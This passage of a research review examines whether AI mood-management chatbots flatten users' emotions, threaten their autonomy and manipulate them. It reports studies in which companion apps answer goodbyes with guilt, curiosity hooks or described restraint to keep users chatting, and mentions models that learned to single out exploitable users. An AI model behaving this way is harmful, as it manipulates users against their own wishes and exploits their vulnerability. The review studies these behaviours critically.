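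The effect of age is harder to judge. Elizabeth Dunn, senior author on the student experiment, points out that students have plenty of chances to meet people and that AI companions might be more valuable to isolated older adults. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, older participants tended to end the month more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. That could be a warning sign, or the chatbot could have been meeting a need that nobody else was. To tell the difference, researchers would have to follow isolated older people for a year to see whether they ended up with more or less human company.

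## Whether flattened affect is a warning sign

The month-long trials of chatbots measured loneliness, dependence and average mood, but their results show little about whether people's moods still varied as much as before. A narrower range is easy to miss because average mood can stay the same when someone's good days become duller and bad days milder. Psychologists call this narrowing flattened affect, where "affect" means feelings and moods. Continuous mood management could plausibly cause it, because a system with a fixed target would lower moods above the target as well as raise those below it. If it worked perfectly, the user's mood would stay at the target.

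### Four ways to seem flat

Suppose the presenter's talk goes well, and she hardly smiles when her colleagues applaud. There are at least four possible explanations:

- Reduced expression: she is delighted but doesn't show it.
- Reduced feeling: the applause barely affects her, and neither did the night before, which she would once have dreaded.
- Loss of pleasure: she dreaded the talk as much as ever, but she doesn't enjoy the applause.
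- Ordinary calm: she was a little nervous and is now quietly pleased.

Software that analyses faces or text detects only expression, so it can't easily tell whether someone feels less or only shows less. People may also express less to a machine for practical reasons, like the PAIR users who softened their wording or wrote less. Showing little emotion isn't necessarily unhealthy either, and someone who rarely smiles but can show delight when she wants to has probably lost nothing. In most of the studies in the review *Emotional Expressive Flexibility and Mental Health* that measured life satisfaction, people who were better at both showing and holding back emotion were more satisfied with their lives, though one study found this in only one of three ethnic groups.

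Clinicians call reduced feeling "emotional blunting" and loss of pleasure "anhedonia". *Emotional Blunting During Antidepressant Treatment* (De las Cuevas, 2026) distinguishes them partly by what happens to unpleasant feelings. Blunting weakens both pleasant and unpleasant feelings, whereas a person with anhedonia may feel as bad as ever. People usually find anhedonia distressing, but their opinions of blunting vary.

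Calm can look like blunted emotion even in careful records of what people feel. *Trait Reappraisal Predicts Affective Reactivity to Daily Positive and Negative Events* reports that people who habitually rethink situations had more positive feelings from day to day, yet good events raised those feelings less. The average increase was 0.081 points, and it was 0.036 points smaller for each extra point on the scale of habitual rethinking. One likely reason is that people who already feel good have less room to feel better.

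### Measuring how feelings change

Researchers usually study these patterns with experience sampling, which gives a series of ratings x₁, x₂, … xₙ for each person. *Measuring affect dynamics* (Pirla, Taquet and Quoidbach, 2022) lists the most common ways to summarise such a series, including these or close variants.

| Measure | Calculation | What a high value means |
|---|---|---|
| Mean (M) | Sum of the ratings, divided by n | The person feels more of the emotion on average |
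| Standard deviation (SD) | Square root of the average of (xᵢ − M)² | Ratings spread widely around the person's own average |
| Mean squared successive difference (MSSD) | Average of (xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ)² | Feelings jump a lot from one rating to the next |
| Inertia (r) | Correlation between each rating and the next | Feelings tend to persist |

The SD ignores the order of the ratings, while the other two measures of change depend on it. In a long series without a trend, they are related by

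MSSD ≈ 2 × SD² × (1 − r).

This follows from averaging the squared difference between two neighbouring ratings. Each rating adds its variance, SD², and their covariance, r × SD², is subtracted twice.

The formula helps explain how someone can be both more changeable and more stuck than other people. A person with an SD of 2 and no inertia has an MSSD of 2 × 4 × 1 = 8. Another person with an SD of 4 and an inertia of .75 has an MSSD of 2 × 16 × .25, which is also 8. The second person's moods range twice as widely but take longer to change, so the typical jump between ratings is the same.

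### What the measures predict

People whose emotions vary less (a lower SD) tend to be slightly better off, which is evidence against treating flatness as a general warning sign. Houben, Van Den Noortgate and Kuppens (2015), in *The relation between short-term emotion dynamics and psychological well-being*, combined 793 results from 79 articles, covering 11,381 people. They found that lower well-being went with more variable emotions (a correlation of −.18), larger jumps (−.21) and more inertia (−.15). These links are weak, since a correlation of −.21 accounts for only about 4% of the differences in well-being between people, and they were stronger for unpleasant emotions than for pleasant ones. Correlations also describe only the general trend, so the few people with almost no variation could still be doing badly.

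High inertia is closer than a low SD to what people fear from flattening, because it suggests that feelings have stopped responding to events. It could instead mean that a person's troubles last longer. Koval, Sütterlin and Kuppens (2016), in *Emotional Inertia is Associated with Lower Well-Being*, tested this second explanation by showing everyone the same ten film clips in the same order. In two groups of students, 302 people in all, those whose feelings carried over more from one clip to the next still had lower well-being, especially if the feelings were unpleasant. Differences in average feeling or variability did not explain the result. But inertia doesn't measure how large the changes are, so a person with tiny mood swings can have less inertia than someone with huge ones.

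Most measures of how feelings change over time add little to a simple average when predicting well-being. *Complex affect dynamic measures add limited information* (Dejonckheere, Mestdagh and colleagues, 2019) compared 16 measures in data from 1,777 people in 15 studies. Average pleasant and unpleasant feelings best predicted depressive symptoms and life satisfaction, each explaining at least 11% of the differences between people. Once those averages were accounted for, no other measure added more than 2 percentage points for depressive symptoms or 3 for life satisfaction. Symptoms of borderline personality disorder, which involves unstable emotions, were an exception. Their best predictor was the standard deviation of unpleasant feelings, which explained 24% of the differences, and higher variability again went with worse symptoms.

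These comparisons measured well-being at about the same time as feelings, so they can't show whether a change in someone's pattern comes before trouble. *Associations Between Daily EMA of Emotional Exhaustion and Monthly Burnout Symptoms* (Berkemeier, Kamphuis and colleagues, 2026) came closer to what a mood app would do, following 18 Dutch employees for six months as they returned to work after stress or burnout. They rated their emotional exhaustion every evening, 3,157 times in total. In months when a person's average was higher than usual, they reported more symptoms of exhaustion and more trouble thinking clearly. The standard deviation of their ratings, a measure of how much the ratings varied, had no significant link to any burnout symptom. With so few people, the study could have missed a modest link, and it tracked exhaustion, not mood in general.

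Another problem with using the SD as a warning sign is that a person's ratings can vary less when their average is near the top or bottom of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 10, someone who averages 5 can have an SD as high as 5, but someone who averages 9 can't exceed 3. A system that made its users much happier could therefore reduce their SD without dulling their reactions.

The meaning of a change in mood variability also depends on how the person feels. *Neuroticism is Associated With Greater Affective Variability at High Levels* (Wenzel, Ringwald and colleagues, 2024) analysed 14 datasets covering 2,389 people, including people high in neuroticism, a tendency toward anxiety, anger and sadness. Their moods changed more than other people's when they were feeling better than usual but less when they were feeling worse, so their bad moods were more persistent. The standard deviation of mood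 can be equally low in someone who is steadily content and someone who is steadily miserable, so a low value alone doesn't show whether a person is doing well.

### Same spread, different meaning

An example shows what these measures miss. Suppose a user has equal numbers of bad, neutral and good days, and rates her mood on them at 2, 5 and 8 out of 10. After some months with a mood app, her ratings could have changed in several ways.

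| Pattern | Bad day | Neutral day | Good day | Mean | SD | Effect of a bad day | Effect of a good day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the app | 2 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 2.45 | −3 | +3 |
| Bad days stop hurting | 5 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 1.41 | 0 | +3 |
| Good days stop pleasing | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 1.41 | −3 | 0 |
| Both shrink | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 0.82 | −1 | +1 |
| Mood improves, but good days stop pleasing | 4 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 1.41 | −3 | 0 |

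The SD falls to 1.41 both when bad days stop hurting and when good days stop pleasing, although most people would welcome the first change and dread the second. The mean stays at 5 when both effects shrink, so it can't be used alone to detect that change. Using the mean and SD together is better but still not enough. In the last row, both are the same as when bad days stop hurting, even though bad days hurt her as much as ever and good days have lost their effect.

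Only the last two columns show what happened. They measure emotional reactivity, which is how much a person's feelings change in response to good and bad events. To estimate it from a diary, researchers can fit an equation such as

mood = baseline + b × (bad event) + c × (good event) + everything else,

where each event counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Before the app, b is −3 and c is +3. Mastronardi, Powers and colleagues (2026), in *Contribution of Emotion Dynamics to Adolescent Psychosocial Well-Being*, plan to use a model of this kind for reactions to stress in 149 Canadian teenagers, with the previous mood rating added so that it captures change.

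Measuring reactivity also distinguishes a person who reacts less to events from one who has fewer events to react to. If the user keeps her original reactions but has only one bad day and one good day in ten, her SD falls from 2.45 to 1.34. An app could cause this by persuading her to avoid anything risky, which might be a problem but is different from losing the ability to feel.

Even a drop in reactivity can be good or bad, depending on its cause. The warehouse packer is better off if bad days stop hurting her because she has learned to leave her work worries at work, but she has lost a useful emotion if she has merely stopped minding the missing guard. A weaker response to good events is harder to defend, though it can also be harmless if the person was already happy.

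### Reactions to events in depression

Psychologists have proposed that depression weakens reactions to both good and bad events. *A meta-analysis of emotional reactivity in major depressive disorder* (Bylsma, Morris and Rottenberg, 2008) combined 19 laboratory studies and found support for this. Compared with healthy people, those with depression reacted less to pleasant material (an effect size of −0.53) and somewhat less to unpleasant material (−0.25). If reactions follow a bell curve, about 70% of healthy people reacted more strongly to pleasant material than the average depressed person did, and about 60% reacted more strongly to unpleasant material. The pattern was similar for reported feelings, outward expression and bodily responses.

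Depressed people's weaker response to unpleasant things may not extend to real threats. In *Major Depression Is Not Associated with Blunting of Aversive Responses* (2013), Grillon, Franco-Chaves and colleagues warned 28 people with depression and 28 without that they might receive an electric shock, and measured how strongly they startled. The threat increased startle at least as much in the people with depression as in those without.

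Diary studies have found nearly the opposite of the laboratory results. People with depression have fewer pleasant feelings overall, but everyday good events tend to lift them more than they lift other people, a pattern called mood brightening. Taylor, Sydeman and colleagues (2026), in *The Roles of Age and Depression in Affective Responsivity*, examined this pattern in 2,022 American adults who described their feelings and any positive events by phone on eight consecutive evenings. The extra lift in people who had screened positive for depression was larger among older adults and shrank over the following ten years. The screening covered the previous 12 months, so some of these people may have recovered by the time of the calls.

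Diary studies also often find stronger reactions to stress in people with depressive symptoms, and Mastronardi and colleagues regard the conflict with laboratory findings as unresolved. Several things could explain it. A film clip means less to most people than a call from an old friend. Depressed people start in a lower mood, which leaves more room for it to improve. They may also notice or report only the good events strong enough to affect them.

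How strongly a person reacts to good events isn't enough to tell whether they are depressed. It makes more sense to compare their reactions with their own earlier ones than with other people's.

### Emotional blunting on antidepressants

Antidepressants provide the best evidence that a treatment can relieve distress and narrow a person's emotions at the same time. De las Cuevas reports that in most studies, about 40% to over 60% of patients on these drugs describe emotional blunting, and that 71% did in one international survey of 953 people. These figures come mostly from surveys, which people with complaints may have been more likely to answer. Some patients report blunting even after their other symptoms have gone, and a questionnaire about sadness and sleep could easily miss it.

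Depression itself can dull feelings, so surveys of patients can't show how much of the dulling comes from their antidepressants. Experiments on healthy people avoid that problem. In *Chronic escitalopram in healthy volunteers has specific effects on reinforcement sensitivity* (Langley, Armand and colleagues, 2023), 32 volunteers took the common antidepressant escitalopram and 34 took a placebo for about 26 days. Neither the volunteers nor the researchers who tested them knew who was taking the drug. The volunteers then did tasks in which they learned which choices earned rewards. Those on escitalopram responded less to the outcomes of their choices, and in one task they were less likely to repeat a choice that had just earned a reward.

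*Computational modelling and neural correlates of reinforcement learning following three-week escitalopram*, which apparently reports on the same trial, found that the drug also reduced learning from punishment. *Exploring the effects of depression and treatment of depression in reinforcement learning* describes an experiment by other researchers in which the related drug citalopram weakened brain responses to both rewarding and unpleasant stimuli.

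These results make it plausible that the drugs themselves cause some blunting, but they concern learning and brain activity more than felt emotion. Langley and colleagues also gave volunteers questionnaires on depression, anxiety and other subjects, and found a significant difference only in sexual function. Volunteers on escitalopram became less responsive to rewards without reporting that they felt any worse.

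Patients disagree about whether blunting is bad, and the same person may change their mind. De las Cuevas describes people who welcome it during a crisis, when their feelings are overwhelming, but later find that they no longer feel like themselves. *Emotional blunting in patients with depression. Part IV* cites a study of 316 patients in which 35% had stopped treatment because of blunting.

None of this shows that software blunts anyone's emotions, since a chatbot does not change brain chemistry the way a drug does. But an app that measured only distress could miss blunting for the same reason that symptom questionnaires do. Doctors can investigate by lowering a patient's dose because, according to De las Cuevas, blunting may then improve, whereas leftover depression may get worse. Taking a break from an app would be a similar test, with less risk than changing a prescription without medical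 advice.

### An alarm for one user

An app could try to detect blunting by tracking how strongly its user's mood responds to events. Suppose she rates her mood four times a day, and one rating in ten follows a good event. A 30-day month then gives 12 ratings after good events and 108 others. If her mood also varies for other reasons with an SD of 2 points, a month-to-month change in her response to good events must exceed about 1.7 points before the app can reliably distinguish it from chance. The app would usually miss a fall in that response from +3 to +2. Real data would make detection harder, because moods carry over between ratings and people skip prompts.

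If the app replaced the user's ratings with its own estimates, her moods could suddenly appear flatter even if they hadn't changed. A statistical model that minimises its errors makes estimates close to the average, so they vary less than the real feelings do. For the best straight-line prediction, the standard deviation of the estimates equals the real standard deviation multiplied by the correlation between the two. With a correlation of .68, like PAIR's for valence, the user's emotional range would appear 32% narrower than it is.

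A drop in one user's reactivity is therefore a reason to ask her about it, but it is too uncertain a sign to trigger an automatic alarm. The question "Do you still enjoy the things you used to?" takes a few seconds to answer and directly addresses loss of pleasure (anhedonia). Also asking whether upsetting things still upset her would help to distinguish anhedonia from general blunting.

### The claim that AI flattens feelings

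In their paper on alignment myopia, Denton and colleagues write that long-term use "may further contribute to affective flattening". They suggest that users adapt how they express emotion to suit AI systems, which are standardised, agreeable and avoid confrontation. They cite no study for this sentence, and their summary table of long-term risks doesn't include flattening. Their explanation also concerns expression, so even if it is right, people might feel as much as ever and just write about it more blandly.

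The same paper also warns of the opposite danger, that systems built to hold people's attention could stir up intense emotions and make public life more volatile. Both could happen, since one app may profit from keeping people calm and another from keeping them agitated. A general prediction about how "AI" affects emotional range is therefore too broad to test.

No study appears to have tested whether AI use flattens what people feel. The existing research comes close in different ways:

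- Phang and colleagues limited their definition of emotional well-being to loneliness, time with other people, dependence and problematic use, none of which measures emotional range.
- Arousal ratings fell in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, but a lower average isn't a narrower range.
- Shimgekar and colleagues tracked how people felt before and after conversations, but not how they reacted to events in the rest of their lives.
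- Quan and colleagues linked feelings to specific events for two weeks, but had no comparison group.

*Beyond Her* (2026) has perhaps the most suitable existing design. It followed 102 users of role-play companion chatbots for 14 days, collecting three short mood reports a day and requiring daily conversations in the first week. Its data might show whether moods varied less in the first week than in the second. But everyone followed the same schedule, so a stressful week at work or boredom with the surveys could also explain a difference. The researchers also recruited experienced users, in whom any flattening might already have happened.

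*Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) provides some evidence on whether chatbots are as bland as Denton and colleagues suggest. It compared users' messages with companion chatbots' replies and found that the chatbots matched the user's main emotion far more often than chance, which it describes as mirroring and amplifying emotion. However, when a user's message scored one point higher on an emotion, the reply scored only 0.09 to 0.33 points higher. If both scores use the same scale, the chatbots reflected feelings in a weakened form. They also expressed less anger than users did. These results are compatible with the proposed explanation, but the study measured how chatbots adapt to people, not whether people adapt to chatbots, as flattening would require.

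### A study that could test it

In a good test, researchers would recruit people who don't yet use AI for emotional support and follow them for about 16 weeks. For the first four weeks, participants would report their feelings and recent events several times a day without using AI for support. The researchers would then randomly assign each of them to use a chatbot that manages their mood, a chatbot that helps only with practical tasks, or a short written diary for eight weeks. For the last four weeks, participants would stop using the chatbots or diary but keep reporting their feelings and recent events.

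Each part has a precedent. In the OpenAI and MIT trial that Shi and colleagues reanalysed, researchers randomly assigned people to four weeks of daily conversations, although many dropped out. In *Experience Sampling-Based Personalized Feedback and Positive Affect*, 81 of 102 people with depression completed a trial in which two of the three groups did experience sampling for six weeks. Berkemeier and colleagues obtained daily ratings for six months by asking one question each evening and letting people who answered at least 85% of the time keep a smart ring.

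Answering questions about feelings might change those feelings, but *Does repeatedly reporting positive or negative emotions in daily life* found no steady rise or fall in reported feelings over a week of frequent questions. That result may not hold over 16 weeks, so it matters that all three groups would answer the same questions.

The event records would need the most care. If the researchers asked only whether anything bad had happened, someone who had stopped minding criticism might answer no, and her weaker reaction would go unrecorded. They should ask instead about specific events, such as an argument, a missed deadline, praise or an invitation. A mood-managing chatbot might also change which events people encounter. The researchers could separate that from changes in people's reactions by showing everyone similar sets of film clips before, during and after the eight weeks, as Koval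 and colleagues did within a single session.

The main results would be the changes in each group's reactions to good events and, separately, to bad events. Such a study can detect changes too small for an app to detect in one person. With 200 people in each group, the earlier calculation gives a margin of error of about 0.17 points for the difference between two groups, compared with 1.7 points for one user. The true margin would be somewhat larger because people would also respond differently to the chatbot.

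The researchers should measure expression separately, for example by asking a friend of each participant how openly the participant shows emotion. If friends saw less emotion but reactions to events stayed the same, Denton and colleagues would be right about expression, but the results would not support the more serious fear that participants feel less. If good events lost their effect only in the mood-management group, the chatbot would be the likely cause.

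The final four weeks would show whether the effect goes away. The first week might be misleading, because people who miss a chatbot may feel unusually low or irritable for a while. If participants' enjoyment of good events returned by the fourth week, the flattening depended on continued use. If it didn't, the researchers would need to follow them for longer to learn whether the change was slow to reverse or permanent.

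## Autonomy, manipulation and who controls the target

Suppose a system manages a user's mood well, she is content, and questionnaires show nothing wrong. Some philosophers and AI researchers think she may still have lost something, because she no longer controls what she cares about or who decides how she should feel.

### Losing a concern without noticing

Imagine a man who feels guilty every Sunday evening because he hasn't phoned his brother. His mood app learns to predict this and starts a playlist he likes before the guilt arrives. A year later he enjoys his Sundays and rarely thinks about his brother. If a friend asks whether anything is missing from his life, he sincerely says no.

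Ifländer and colleagues call this kind of change "affective self-alienation". They mean that a person's emotional responses gradually stop reflecting her own history of judging what matters, and come to reflect the system's influence instead. Their argument has four steps:

1. Emotions direct attention, so they affect what a person notices, what seems important to her and what she looks into further.
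2. A system that keeps changing her emotions therefore changes what she notices as well as what she wants.
3. People usually discover that they have neglected something by feeling guilt, regret or unease about it.
4. If the system has changed those feelings too, she may never discover the loss, and her new responses will feel like her own.

Ifländer and colleagues compare this to adaptive preferences, the philosophers' term for preferences people form by adjusting to their circumstances. For example, a girl who can't go to school may come to believe that she never wanted to. In such cases, limited options or social pressure change what a person believes or chooses. They think AI systems can act more directly, by changing the person's feelings.

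The argument gives a good reason not to treat a user's contentment as proof that a system has served her well, but it doesn't show that she has been harmed. People also lose concerns in healthy ways without noticing, as when a woman gets over an old boyfriend. The man may even be right to feel less guilty if his brother only calls to borrow money.

To tell these cases apart, the man needs evidence beyond his present feelings. He could reread what he wrote about his brother before he had the app, ask his friends what they have noticed, or see how he feels after a month without the app. No one appears to have tried these checks with users of mood-managing AI, so affective self-alienation is a plausible harm that nobody has yet observed.

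### The last word on one's own feelings

In *When Good Design Becomes the Problem*, Kim (2026) defends "affective sovereignty", people's right to remain the ultimate interpreters of their own emotions. On this view, a system can wrong someone by telling her what she feels before she has worked it out, even if it doesn't change her mood.

Kim proposed measuring this with an "Interpretive Override Score", the share of conversational turns in which the system names an emotion before the user does. In a simulation, notifying users and letting them opt out reduced the score from 32.4% to 14.1%. No people took part, so the result doesn't show that anyone is better off with a lower score.

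Kim later concluded that the score misses a more common chatbot behaviour. In the chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied, 36.3% of chatbot messages restated what the user had said in a tidier, more confident form. If a woman writes that everything feels "sort of heavy and stupid" and the chatbot replies that she is overwhelmed and frustrated with herself, she may accept that wording and stop looking for a better one. Kim believes that searching for the right word itself helps people regulate an emotion, so even an accurate summary could deprive her of that benefit. Therapists also summarise, but then they wait, whereas a chatbot summarises again in its next message. Kim doesn't claim that such summaries are harmful in general, and admits that nobody can yet measure whether someone stopped searching too early.

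People are not always right about their own feelings. A man who shouts that he isn't angry is probably mistaken, and a good friend may tell him so. The right Kim defends is therefore more convincing as a claim about authority than about accuracy. A system may suggest that a user seems angry, but her answer should determine what it does next.

Users can easily come to trust a number on a screen over their own judgment of how they feel. According to *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of 102 papers on human-computer interaction, self-tracking technologies were supposed to reveal users' "true self" but often caused anxiety and self-criticism. For example, someone who feels fine may doubt that feeling after seeing a stress score of 82.

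### Choosing what to show

More accurate emotion recognition would not remove every objection to these systems. In *Technosocial risks of ‘ideal’ emotion recognition technologies*, Prégent (2026) imagines systems that read emotions accurately in real time and argues that they would damage social life because of that accuracy.

People often have good reasons to show a feeling they don't fully have. A nurse hides her worry to reassure a patient, and a teacher hides his frustration so that a struggling student won't give up. A man may apologise to his sister while he is still irritated, because he knows he was wrong and means to get over it. If she wore glasses that displayed the word "irritated" during the apology, she might reject it. In Prégent's view, his sincerity depends on whether he stands by the apology and acts on it over time, not on what he feels at that moment. The glasses would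 make it harder for him to commit to the apology before his feelings match it.

One objection is that people would adapt, as they have to other losses of privacy. Prégent replies that if people judged an apology by how much guilt a system detected, it could no longer begin to repair a relationship while feelings are still mixed. But that assumes people would treat the reading as decisive. The person receiving the apology might instead come to expect some irritation in the person apologizing, and value the apology more because it took effort.

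Prégent's argument applies mainly to readings that other people see and trust, so it is weak against an app that shows its estimate only to the user. The argument doesn't require the readings to be accurate, because a wrong label would spoil the apology just as much if the sister believed it. In *To Regulate or to Be Regulated?*, Uğuz (2025) treats the freedom to keep feelings private as part of personal autonomy. Losing that freedom matters most when the person reading the label has power over the person it describes.

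### Music, friends, alcohol and medicine

People already manage their moods with outside help, which complicates all of these arguments. They put on a sad album, phone a friend, drink a glass of wine or take an antidepressant for years. Parents, schools and novels have also shaped what they find funny, shameful or worth being angry about, so if outside influence made feelings inauthentic, nobody would have authentic ones.

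This reply refutes the idea that feelings belong to a person only if they come from her alone. A better test is whether she would still accept a change in her feelings if she knew how it had come about and could undo it. Most people who play sad music on purpose would easily pass this test, but the man with the playlist might not if he learned why he had stopped thinking about his brother.

AI systems could still differ from the older methods in what they know about the person, how constantly they are present, whether their aims are hidden and how hard they are to leave.

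An AI system can combine a detailed record of what a user has told it with what worked on many other people. It therefore knows more about the user than most strangers do, and more than a brewery, which knows nothing about the individual drinker. It still knows far less about the user's life than most spouses do, so its knowledge differs from other people's in degree. That knowledge can still be dangerous, because models have learned in training to pick out users they could exploit.

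An AI system can be both always available and responsive, a combination that few people have had before. An antidepressant works around the clock, but the dose doesn't change when the patient has an argument. A friend responds to the argument, but also sleeps, gets bored and has problems of their own. The system's availability and responsiveness each differ from those of older methods only in degree, but a friend's limits also create breaks in which a person finds out how she feels without help.

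Influence with hidden aims differs in kind from open influence, whether it comes from an AI or a person. Farina gives the example of a friend who invites you for a morning run because you once said you wanted to run more but disliked running alone. The friend influences you, but you know why. In *Othello*, Iago also influences his victim's emotions, but he conceals his reasons, and Farina regards this as manipulation. She adds that manipulation can result from carelessness as well as intent. An app can be open about its reasons, like the friend, or conceal them, like Iago. AI may also introduce a new case, in which nobody knows the reasons for the influence. If training has rewarded long conversations, a company may not know which feelings its chatbot has learned to produce, so it can't tell the user.

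AI systems are often easier to give up than other things people use to manage their emotions. Heavy drinkers can suffer dangerous physical withdrawal, and patients often have to reduce antidepressants gradually. Research so far hasn't found chatbots nearly as hard to quit. However, some companion chatbots ask users to stay, which alcohol and medication can't do.

Of the four differences, only hidden aims can turn acceptable influence into manipulation. The other three make a hidden aim easier to achieve, because the system has more information and more time, and the user finds it harder to leave.

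### Facebook's emotional contagion experiment

The best-known attempt to change people's emotions without telling them took place in January 2012, when Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academics altered what 689,003 people saw in their News Feeds for a week. The journal PNAS published the results in June 2014. A month later, it published a statement by its editor-in-chief, Verma, in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*.

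For some users, Facebook's software hid a share of friends' posts that contained a positive word, and for others, a share of those that contained a negative word. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden at any one viewing, depending on the user. For comparison groups, the software hid a similar proportion of posts at random. Kramer and colleagues then counted the emotional words in users' own posts.

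| Posts that Facebook reduced | Change in users' positive words (percentage points) | Change in users' negative words (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.10 | +0.04 |
| Negative | +0.06 | −0.07 |

The largest change was one fewer positive word in every thousand. The standardized effects ranged from 0.001 to 0.02, at most a tenth of what researchers conventionally call small.

Kramer and colleagues argued that such effects matter at Facebook's scale, where even an effect size of 0.001 would have corresponded to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. But they measured the words people posted rather than how they felt. Someone whose friends seem gloomy may keep good news to herself out of tact, and share it more freely when they seem cheerful.

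Coviello, Sohn and colleagues (2014), in *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks*, studied the same question without altering anyone's feed. They found that rain changed the emotional content of people's posts and of their friends' posts in cities where it wasn't raining. For every person the rain affected directly, it altered the posts of about one to two others. This is evidence that emotional expression spreads, but it again shows only what people wrote.

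The experiment caused a large dispute over consent, though its measured effect was small. Kramer and colleagues wrote that users had consented by accepting Facebook's data policy when they opened an account. EPIC, an American privacy group, says on its page *Consumer Cases* that the policy in force at the time didn't mention research, and that Facebook added the word four months after the experiment. Facebook replied that users had consented under the policy with or without that word, as Vincent (2014) reported in *Facebook added 'research' clause to user agreement 4 months after experiments began*.

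Cornell University, where the two academics worked, had decided that the project fell outside its rules on human research because Facebook ran it for internal purposes. Verma accepted that a private company had no duty to follow the federal rules, but was concerned that Facebook may not have fully respected the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

*Staking out the unclear ethical terrain of online social experiments* points out that no researcher read the posts in Facebook's experiment and that software was already choosing what users saw, details that some media coverage got wrong. The existing filtering makes the experiment look less unusual, but it also means that Facebook could have been influencing what people wrote every day without publishing the results.

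The experiment barely changed anyone, but it was manipulative by Farina's test because users couldn't know why some of their friends' posts had disappeared. An antidepressant may change a patient far more without manipulating her, if she knows what it does and chooses to take it.

### Companion apps that resist goodbyes

Companion apps offer a clearer case of conflicting aims, because a user who says goodbye has just said she wants to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular apps respond. GPT-4o played a user who chatted for four turns and then said goodbye, 200 times per app. Two people then judged whether the app's reply was emotionally manipulative.

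| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps, and including Flourish would lower it to 31%. Of the manipulative replies, 34% suggested that the user was leaving too soon, 21% implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, and 20% pressed the user with questions. In 16%, the chatbot hinted at something the user would miss, and in 13% it described holding them back, sometimes by the arm. Others ignored the goodbye.

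Results from Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, show that a companion chatbot can let users leave. It is less clear why the other apps don't. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers picked popular characters, so a possessive reply could come from how someone wrote the character, the model's training or the company's instructions.

To measure how manipulative replies to a goodbye affect people, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes, say goodbye and receive one of six replies. After a polite farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.2 messages on average. After "before you go, I want to say one more thing", which plays on the fear of missing out, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The other manipulative replies kept people for 42 to 63 seconds. The researchers describe the largest increase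 as fourteenfold, though their averages imply nearly 16 times as many messages and about six times as much time.

The analysis suggests that people stayed out of curiosity after the hint about one more thing, and out of anger after the other replies, as they wrote back to object. Enjoyment didn't explain why they stayed, and guilt had no detectable role. Among 250 people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% were polite about it. One person offered to talk again after eight that evening, just after the chatbot had "grabbed" them by the arm.

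The experiment probably overstates how well these tricks work in daily life. Participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to, and someone who really has to leave, say for work, may be less curious. The hint about one more thing also prolongs a conversation almost automatically, because the user has to reply to find out what it is. The experiment can't show whether people who stay another minute today use the app more next month.

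Customers' disapproval may not stop companies from using the most effective method. In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average rating on a 100-point scale was 74 for physical restraint and 70 for the plea not to leave, compared with 46 for a neutral farewell. The hint about one more thing averaged 43, not significantly different from the neutral farewell, even though people recognised it as more manipulative. A company worried about its reputation would therefore have reason to stop using guilt but continue using hints that make users curious.

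### Moods at work

An employer that pays for a mood-management system may also choose its target. *Artificial Intelligence for Emotion Regulation at Work* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reviews such systems, some of which clearly help workers. In one study, call-centre workers felt less stressed when software changed the pitch of customers' voices. Another system uses ChatGPT to reword abusive messages. Both change what the worker hears or reads, so she may not realise how upset the customer is.

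Other systems try to change how the worker reacts. Lee and colleagues imagine software that detects a programmer's stress over a serious bug and suggests a mindfulness exercise. The suggestion may be welcome if the bug is the only cause of the stress. But if the programmer is stressed because the deadline is impossible, the exercise makes the deadline easier to bear and gives the manager less reason to move it.

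Many employers already require emotional labour, the effort of producing particular emotions, such as cheerfulness towards rude callers. Lee and colleagues warn that monitoring could force workers to display required feelings they don't have, which can lead to burnout, and that people may narrow their emotional lives to fit the software's categories. Prégent fears "affective auditing", in which a school might judge a teacher on whether he felt irritated instead of on how well he hid it from the class.

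Consent gives workers limited protection, because someone who can refuse only by resigning hasn't agreed freely. Some laws restrict emotion recognition at work, but a system can also manage workers' moods using what they type.

Suppose the warehouse packer's mood app belongs to her employer, who wants fewer upset workers. Calming her would then also save the employer the cost of repairing the conveyor. She would be worse off than an ordinary app user because she may not know the app's real target, the app is present on every shift, and she could lose her job if she stopped using it.

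### Private calm and shared protest

A system that soothes people individually could also weaken collective protest. Suppose ten packers know about the missing guard. The angriest will complain on her own, the next will join once one person has complained, the third once two have, and so on. Without the app, all ten complain. If the app calms the angriest packer just enough that she waits for someone else to go first, nobody complains, although the other nine are as angry as before. Measuring the workers' average mood would show a slight improvement but not the lost complaints.

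I invented this arrangement to make the point, and a small change to it would alter the result. If two packers were willing to go first, calming one of them would make no difference. But an employer's app would probably try to calm everyone.

Ifländer and colleagues suggest, citing research on social media, that a steady supply of pleasant content may reduce people's motivation to engage in politics. No study appears to have tested whether AI mood management reduces protest. The closest evidence comes from individuals playing a game, where those who rethought their outrage accepted more unfair offers.

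Calming people doesn't always weaken a protest. The packers might write a better complaint after a night's sleep, and anger can drive protests that are foolish or unjust. But a private chatbot could weaken a justified protest without calming anyone, because complaining to each other is how people learn that others share their grievance. If all ten packers complain to a chatbot about the missing guard on the same night, each may still arrive the next morning thinking she is the only one who minds.

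## Design limits and the evidence for each

The warehouse packers would have been safer with an app that asked each of them what she wanted and kept her answer from their employer. Researchers and lawmakers have proposed many such limits, but hardly anyone has tested one directly. The best evidence comes from randomized trials of the behaviour that a limit would restrict, such as a chatbot's attempts to bond with its users. These trials can show that the behaviour harms users, but a company might still comply with the limit in a way that achieves little. Other limits are supported only by observational studies or by argument.

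### Letting the user set the target, and leave

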